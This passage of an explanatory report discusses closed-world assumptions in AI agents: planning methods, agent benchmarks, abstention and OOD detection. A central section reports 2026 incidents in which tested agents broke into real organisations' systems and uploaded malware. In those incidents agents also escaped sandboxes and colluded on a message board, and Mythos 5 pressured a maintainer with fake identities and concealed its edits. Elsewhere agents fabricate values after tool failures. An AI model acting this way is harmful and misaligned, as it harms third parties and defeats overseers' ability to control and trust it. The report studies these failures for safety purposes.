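- **A state space**, the set of situations that the analysis is about.
- **A mapping from observations to states**, to work out which state a new page of text corresponds to.
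- **Certified transitions**, records that action a led from state s to state s′ which someone has checked, and not just inferred from the order of events.
- **A termination criterion**, a signal that the task is done.

The last three depend on the first, and Jeong and colleagues argue that no single state space works for every goal. For example, two visits to an online shop might differ only in what is in the basket. An agent summarising product reviews can treat them as the same state, but an agent that has to pay can't. A description detailed enough for every possible goal would have to keep nearly the whole history of the visit, and any shorter one suits only some goals. Without a fixed set of states, transition probabilities are undefined, so more data would not help to estimate them.

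A POMDP is designed for agents that can't see the state directly, but it doesn't answer this question because its rule for updating beliefs already uses the list of states and the transition probabilities. The robot that searched two rooms for a parcel could update its beliefs because a designer had given it the two rooms.

The argument is right about what is useful, but its mathematical claim is too strong. The set of all possible histories is a valid state space, and the computer behind a terminal has a definite state in its memory and on its disk. The agent lacks a state space that it can observe and that is small enough to learn from. It therefore has to compress its history, but nobody knows what to keep until the user states the goal.

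### Writing down what should be true next

The proposed remedy, the State-Centric Decision Process (SDP), makes the agent build its own states as it works. It has four operations:

- **Propose** writes a chain of checkable statements leading from the present situation to the goal.
- **Realize** chooses an action that should make the next statement true.
- **Validate** compares the result with the chain and returns a number k, which is how many statements in a row, starting with the next one, now hold. If k is 0, the agent tries a different action.
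- **Replan** rewrites the rest of the chain after a set number of failures.

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, a language model writes statements of the conditions a plan needs, such as "The agent's inventory contains a metal pot". Seven statements were enough for boiling water, which takes 36 actions in the simulator's own solution. PLANEX, the monitor for the robot Shakey, also compared the world with the conditions its plan needed, but it derived those conditions from the operators.

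The method can detect a failed action but not an effect that no statement mentions. If the statement is "the disk is less than 90% full", an agent that frees the space by deleting the only copies of the user's papers passes the check.

The paper also proves that the resulting states have the Markov property if each state includes the remaining plan. The proof assumes that the environment's response depends on earlier events only through the current state and plan, which is already most of the Markov property. A website that blocks the agent after its hundredth request violates this assumption unless a statement in the state records the number of requests.

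### What the travel results measure

TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip of three to seven days within a budget and other constraints. SDP produced fully acceptable plans for 61.7% of the 180 validation tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and for 65.6% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The next best method, ATLAS, reached 44.4% with a larger model. Five other methods that Jeong and colleagues ran with Flash-Lite scored between 7.2% and 15.0%.

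These are large differences, but on TravelPlanner the researchers, not the agent, built the state space. They wrote the checks as ordinary Python code and the template for the chain of statements, which has 11 statements for a three-day trip to one city. Before each choice, their program removed every hotel, flight or restaurant that would break a constraint the official scorer tests. The model then picked from at most 30 of the remaining options, so any choice would pass. The result is good evidence that closing a problem helps when someone knows all its rules, and STRIPS worked for the same reason.

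ScienceWorld is a better test of the idea, because there the model wrote the statements and judged most of them itself. SDP scored 59.2, compared with 47.9 for the next best method using the same model. On long tasks, it led 50.4 to 34.8.

The paper's ablations estimate how much each operation contributes.

| | ScienceWorld | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 | 96.7 |
| Without checking results | 15.7 | 75.0 |
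| Without replanning | 27.5 | 74.7 |
| At most one statement confirmed per action | 32.0 | 96.7 |

The TravelPlanner column uses a different score from the pass rates above. The researchers estimated the scores for the reduced versions instead of running them. They took recordings of the full method and scaled down its scores, for example by the share of steps that had succeeded at the first attempt. They think the true losses would be larger, since one unchecked error leads to others. But ReAct, a simple method with no such check, scored 36.4 on the same ScienceWorld tasks, more than twice the estimate for SDP without checking. An agent without the check can apparently still recover from mistakes in ways the scaling ignores, so the estimates may well exaggerate the losses.

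A model can also get this check wrong. In two sets of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the final answer was correct in 79% and 60% of the runs in which the model had judged that the goal was met.

### Has internet training opened the world?

There are good reasons to hold the opposing view, that a model trained on much of the internet no longer has a closed world worth worrying about. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already reliably answer questions about what an action requires and causes. A year earlier, *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* used a language model's common sense, without asking a person, to handle situations that a robot's planner had not foreseen. Unawareness, in the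 sense of having no term for something, is now rare for everyday things such as an alarm or a ladder.

But having a term for something doesn't determine how an agent treats a fact it can't find. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In its example, a model is asked whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and is given a list of titles that don't contain the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search.

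With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. They did worst when only the type of source indicated that the list was partial. Gemma never answered "unknown" in those cases, and the other two did so at most a quarter of the time. All three models are small, and larger ones may do better.

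In ClosureBench, where the prompt states which records are complete, the most common mistake was the opposite one. Belardinelli and colleagues found both mistakes in a version with two sources. Models sometimes ignored a complete source that answered the question, and sometimes treated a fact's absence from an incomplete source as proof that it was false. These models therefore don't consistently assume either a closed world or an open one. How they interpret missing information depends on the model and on how the prompt describes the source.

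### Ask, report or invent

Agents have to decide what to do about such gaps as well as answer questions about them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and a version with a single change, such as a missing tool or two records that disagree, where it should refuse or ask instead. The 17 models tested got both tasks right in between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of pairs.

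Agents did best when a necessary tool was missing, averaging 67%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 97%. They did worst when sources conflicted, at 28%. A missing tool is easy to notice because the complete list of tools is in the context window, but there is no such list of the facts a task needs.

In the tasks where agents should have held back, they behaved as follows.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
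|---|---|
| Held back, and refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without telling the user | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then told the user it had held back | 2.6% |

For problems that emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the evidence had appeared in a tool's result. Seven models, for instance, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. These agents resemble Dennett's first robot, which had the information it needed but did not use it. More facts in the context window would not have helped them.

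Agents sometimes make up answers when a tool fails, but much less often when the tool reports the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool reported an error or a timeout, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of answers were dishonest by the paper's definition, which includes passing on the unusable text as if it were the value. Doing that is careless but won't always mislead anyone. When a search succeeded but returned no data, which is the case closest to the closed world assumption, the rate was 8.1%.

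The main experiment used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, and a larger model from the same family graded the answers. Three other models showed the same general pattern. Sethi and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy. When the prompt required the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But some tools can't give the agent an error message. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failure, because it returns its best matches whether or not the answer is among them.

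Giving an agent someone to ask is not enough either. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a person. The table shows how often an agent solved a task within three attempts.

| Model and task | With all the information | When it had to ask |
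|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% |

These figures understate the quality of an agent's questions, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps. When it had the task description but could not explore the database, they covered 11%, because most gaps became visible only while working on the task.

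Training on internet text doesn't fill all of these gaps. For example, a user wants a count of "quick pit stops" from a motor-racing database, but nothing defines how fast "quick" is. Any large model has been trained on text about pit stops, but the threshold this user has in mind isn't on the internet. The agent has to recognize that it needs a number it doesn't have, and that a plausible guess isn't good enough.

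Agents can get better at handling missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask more useful questions, and it then solved more tasks. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often act on details they have assumed rather than observed. Making GPT-5-mini look for missing information before each action raised its success rate in a simulated household by 7.4 points. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but held back less reliably.

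### Benchmarks as closed worlds

Most of what researchers know about these agents comes from benchmarks, which close all five lists in advance. WebArena, which Shuyan Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the agent private copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Nobody else uses the copies, so only the agent changes them. They also keep the agent away from real people and systems, which some other tests have failed to do. A program checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. In τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. A language model plays each customer from a written script, and the test compares the final database with the one that correct service would have produced.

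As with the planning competitions, fixing everything lets researchers compare agents fairly, but it also affects which behaviour scores well. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. Sethi and colleagues add that an honest report of a failed tool usually scores the same as an invented value, since neither is the right answer. If one guess in three is correct and there is nobody to ask, an agent that always guesses scores 33% on such tasks, while one that admits it lacks the information scores zero.

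Even a benchmark that tests whether agents ask questions has to make a closed-world assumption. The "person" in HiL-Bench is a language model with a list of the gaps that the designers put into the task. It replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, so an agent would lose marks for asking about a real ambiguity that the designers had overlooked.

### Letting people judge the result

Letting people decide what counts as success can make a test less enclosed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a patch succeeds if it passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the software projects involved reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore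 scaled its results so that 68% approval counted as 100%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some broke other code or did not fix the problem, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The test program's conditions for success included none of those conventions.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR staff.

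Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. This seems to be uncommon on SWE-bench Verified, where the maintainers checked 27 problems and found only one for which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that gives agents whole freelance projects taken from real work. An agent's score is the share of projects in which human judges rate its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, but that score predates the current models.

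A professional's work meets many requirements that the client never wrote down, so a large rise in this score would be good evidence that agents are coming to treat the world as more open. The projects are still closed in one respect, because each ends with a finished product that someone can compare with another. An agent that looks after a company's servers or answers its customers has no such endpoint, and the people and systems it deals with keep changing while it works.

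## What happened when AI agents under test reached real people and systems?

A test that runs an agent on a private copy of a website is closed only if the agent can't reach anything beyond the copy. Engineers met this problem long before language models. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, of the University of Sussex, described an example in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, so they had a program wire up transistors on a real circuit board in many different ways, score each circuit's output, and make varied copies of the best. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio rather than an oscillator. It picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

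The score rewarded the right output regardless of its source. Neither Bird and Layzell's description of the problem nor the search program represented the computers in the room. The program kept the circuit because it scored well. In a simulation containing only the listed parts, the same circuit would have had no signal to receive.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents also reached things outside their tests. Unlike the search program, these agents could describe what they had found, and investigators could read their reasoning.

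### A prompt that was wrong about the internet

A *capture-the-flag* exercise tests hacking skill. The tester hides a piece of information, the "flag", in a made-up company's network, and the agent has to break in and find it. Anthropic gives its Claude models such exercises before release, without the filters against hacking that its public products have. In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, which involved one more run. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

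The prompts in all seven runs said that the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took some 1,800 actions without success, then found a real company with almost the same name and a website it could reach, and attacked that instead. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. It made the same mistake in three other runs. When researchers interrupted the transcript to question the model, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. It most often guessed that the organisers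 had made an arrangement with the company.

The machine that an internal research model was targeting shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed that neighbouring machines were targets meant for other contestants, and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

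Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python packages. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that on the real internet this would be an attack, and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the possibility that it was on the real internet, partly because the systems it met gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. When security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

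The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried seven more times, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine that it took to be part of the exercise.

These mistakes resemble two of the assumptions that Reiter listed for databases, although the comparison is this report's and not Anthropic's. The unique names assumption says that different names refer to different things. Opus 4.7 assumed the converse, that the same name refers to the same thing. This is true in logic, where a name in a formula refers to exactly one object, but companies can share a name. The other models' mistakes were closer to domain closure. If the only machines that exist are the ones in the exercise, then any machine the agent can reach must be one of them.

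The resemblance is only partial, because a database with a closed domain can't represent an object that it doesn't list. Mythos 5 did explicitly consider that it might be on the real internet, but dismissed the possibility.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

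In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. UK AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

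The testers knew that an agent could reach real people but didn't expect it to act against them, so they hadn't told it not to, and they had no monitoring designed to catch such behavior during a run.

The testers' runs were also less independent than they seemed. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Because one run could affect the next, it would be a mistake to apply the rate of 10 in 122 to other tests.

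OpenAI had assumed that the controls isolating its models from the internet would hold. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR, found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

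### Did the models act on a false belief?

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was mostly that the models had believed the real systems were simulations. It called this conclusion "arguably reasonable", since the prompts had stated that there was no internet. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, in which the models themselves don't behave as their developers intended. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three in the report, had stopped on its own.

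By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. It now identified two kinds of misalignment, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on) and *recklessness* (continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm). METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

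The two explanations make different predictions. If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*. Researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful step, edited what the model had seen, and ran the model from that point many times. For replays longer than one step, another Claude model made up the results of the tool calls. The researchers could then compare how often the model took the harmful step with and without the edit.

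| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
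| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead just as often, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole cause. Belief did make some difference, because the flat statement stopped the original plan. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty that the target was real before it would stop, which is reckless even if its doubts were sincere. When a researcher asked for the chance that its target was real, it answered 5%. An agent that goes ahead at 5%, and whose estimates are accurate, will attack a real target one time in 20. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding, Mythos 5 lowered the figure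 to 1 or 2%.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It wrongly believed that it had permission, though it had hardly considered whether it did. When researchers asked who exactly had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

The internal research model fits the false-belief explanation best. It always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. But the stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July was partly luck. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about two thirds of runs would end within 200 actions. If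 the same reasoning kept leading to the same decision, the attack could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Mythos 5 could recognise the signs that it had dismissed. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had labelled only 1% as real and 72% as part of the simulation. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the run had read a prompt saying that there was no internet, which the copies had not, and anyone who trusted that prompt would discount some of the evidence.

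The model's answers changed during the run, which trust in the prompt doesn't explain. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers to a follow-up question. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, even though the prompt was the same and the model had since seen more of the real internet. The model seems to have kept going because of its own recent activity. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

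### Repeating the test in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce.

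The replications can't settle the dispute about belief, because in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded, correctly this time, that its situation was fake in some way. They do show that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the newer models in the same kind of exercise.

Anthropic also looked at training. Many of its training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was fake. The websites were fake, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell fake websites from real ones. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the behaviour became less common as training went on.

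### Sixteen corrections

The Institute tested how much correction Mythos 5 would need. Its blog post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. When a long task fills the context window, software has the model write a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about its situation.

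With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's against the false-belief explanation, because the model could give the right answer and still act against it. Anthropic's flat statement may have worked better because the model read it immediately before acting, whereas the clarifications were part of a long summary. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued with attacks that, when asked, they said would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real,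 the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human developers have such files. Models argued in 34% of answers that the exercise had to be solvable, and in 26% that every other route looked blocked. People can reason this way about puzzles, but McCarthy had warned that such conjectures aren't safe outside them. In fewer than 1% of answers, models argued that the maintainer wasn't on the list of excluded targets, which applies the strict closed world assumption to a list that nobody had meant to be complete.

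All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack, which the researchers see as a sign of "motivated reasoning". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model arguing the truth, that the maintainer was real, had good arguments available. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is more convincing evidence because it means a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

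The Institute then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 were all at 1% or below. However, they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were made up.

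Anthropic published its own study of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the Institute's post. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the Institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic called the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). This behaviour goes beyond the company's earlier incidents, in which it had found no attempt to conceal evidence.

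### How much do the designers' choices explain?

"You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She compares the incidents to older "reward hacks", shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but not the intended one. Bird and Layzell's radio is an example. In her view, saying an AI is "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible.

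Several findings support her. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. When its researchers replayed the internal model's run and allowed the model to give up if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. In each case the designers had assumed that an agent would either solve the task or fail harmlessly.

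Agents can also overstep when nobody has asked them to hack. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming and data work that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. UK AISI reports that some of its agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that developers still can't prevent such behaviour despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

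Mitchell's explanation and misalignment are compatible, because designers also choose how to train a model. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on exercises that included impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version because its employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment in the tests at the time. Anthropic later gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 more of these exercises and found less biased reasoning than in the released model, with an average score of 2.8 against 4.1 on a scale where 1 is best. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out of the released model's training.

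## Can a system tell that it has met something its model lacks?

Mythos 5 could represent the real internet but misjudged whether it was connected to it. A system with no term for what it has met can't even consider that it has met it, though it might still detect that its model fits badly. Researchers have studied this kind of detection most closely in image recognition, because the experiment is easy to set up. They train a program on some kinds of object and then show it another kind.

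### Why a ladder has to be a parcel, a trolley or a person

Suppose the office robot's camera software sorts whatever it sees into three classes: parcel, trolley and person. A neural network of this sort computes a number for each class, called a *logit*, and turns the logits f₁, f₂ and f₃ into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p(class i) = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)*

The three probabilities add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera, so the network has to classify the painter's ladder as a parcel, a trolley or a person. The probabilities are often unequal, although a designer might hope for an even spread when none of the three classes fits.

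In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) use the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates classes with a plane, to explain why. If the training pictures show dogs, frogs and birds, the plane separates the dogs from the frogs and birds. The classifier then labels anything on the dogs' side a dog, even a raccoon that is far from every dog in the training set.

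They call the region far from all the training examples *open space*, and measure the risk of claiming too much of it:

*open space risk = volume of open space labelled "dog" / total volume labelled "dog"*

*Open-set recognition* means choosing a classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of this risk and the errors on known examples. Reducing one can increase the other. A classifier that accepted only exact copies of its training pictures would have no open space risk, but it would reject new pictures of dogs. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second plane and labels as "dog" only what falls in the slab between the two. This can exclude the raccoon, although the slab still extends without limit in other directions.

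They also define how open a problem is:

*openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))*

The openness of a recognition problem can be calculated from the number of classes a program learns, the number it has to recognise, and the number it meets in testing. If it learns ten classes, has to recognise those ten, and meets a hundred in testing, the problem is 57% open. Researchers can calculate this for a benchmark, but not for a real setting such as an office, where nobody knows how many classes will turn up.

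### Scoring how familiar an input is

*Out-of-distribution detection* keeps the ordinary classifier and adds a score for how well an input fits the training data. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different one, the negative energy:

*−E(x) = T log Σ exp(fᵢ/T)*

T is a constant, which can simply be 1. The program accepts the input as a known kind if −E(x) is above a threshold τ, and otherwise answers "none of these". The designer sets τ using known examples alone, typically so that 95% of them pass. Here are two made-up images:

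| Image | Logits | Highest probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parcel | 12, 2, 1 | 99.99% | 12.0 |
| A ladder | 6, −4, −5 | 99.99% | 6.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in both rows, so its output is the same even though every logit for the ladder is lower. The energy score also depends on how large the logits are, and a threshold of 9 would flag the ladder. On a network trained to sort small pictures into ten classes, the energy score missed 33% of outliers on average, against 51% for the softmax score. Further training with a large set of outlier pictures reduced the energy score's miss rate to about 3%.

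That last figure depends on which outliers the network is given. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there.

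Li and colleagues argue more broadly that these scores measure something other than novelty. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may not have learned any feature that distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so it may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence. Conversely, an ordinary photograph of two familiar objects lowers the network's confidence in any one label, though nothing in the picture is new. Across 14 image models, scores based on logits missed over 60% of outliers on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. Larger models did better, but performance improved slowly with size. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel examples, and it could not fully separate them even with the largest model's internal features. They treat the remaining error of about 5% as irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a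 more flexible classifier might find a difference that the linear one missed.

Models trained on pictures and captions from the web change the problem, since no fixed list of classes limits what they can recognise. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of these models on 560 concepts, including fictional things, things that have changed over time, and things seen from odd viewpoints. An image counted as recognised only if it matched its own phrase more closely than 95% of unrelated images matched any phrase on the list, so a model could fail on an image and still pick the right phrase for it from a few options. No model recognised as many as 80% of the images, or 60% of a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average rose from 23% for models released in 2021 to 52% for those released in 2025, but almost all of that gain had come by 2024.

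### When no amount of ordinary data is enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that there are limits to how well a system can learn to detect novelty. They call detection *learnable* over a set of situations if some algorithm, given only ordinary examples, gets as close as you like to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this in every situation in the set, whatever kind of novelty appears.

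If the set contains all possible situations, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because familiar and unfamiliar situations can overlap. A dangerous package may look exactly like an ordinary parcel. Whether the robot should flag a package that looks like this depends partly on how common dangerous ones are, which it cannot learn from ordinary parcels.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Suppose every object in the building carries a patterned label. Some patterns belong to parcels and the rest to other things, and no rule determines which. From a thousand parcels, the robot learns about a thousand patterns. When it meets a new pattern, it can't tell whether the pattern belongs to a parcel, because its training data could have come from a building where it does or from one where it doesn't.

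For standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that the result is of little practical use. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, and no robot will see more than a tiny fraction of them.

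Detection can become possible with an assumption about the novel events themselves. The most intuitive assumption is that everything novel differs from everything ordinary by more than some distance τ. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analyse a procedure that in this case accepts whatever lies within τ of an example the system has already seen and flags the rest. It never misses a novel event, because nothing novel lies that close to an ordinary example, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the examples fill in the ordinary region. If that region has a bounded size, a designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that without this gap or a similar assumption, detection can remain unlearnable even if the algorithm may take as many examples as each situation needs.

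Fang and colleagues give another set of conditions under which a system can learn to detect novel inputs. One is realizability, which Bayesian learners also needed and which here means that at least one detector the system could learn makes no mistakes. The other is that ordinary and novel inputs together are spread fairly evenly over a limited range.

Nobody can check from ordinary data that the gap exists, because that is a claim about things that haven't happened yet. The gap must also exist in the features the system uses. A ladder is very unlike a parcel, but a network that has learned only what separates parcels from trolleys may place it among the parcels. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors that only rank inputs from familiar to strange, so the difficulty goes beyond setting the threshold.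 The paper concludes that designers need different detectors for different situations and shouldn't expect a universal one.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

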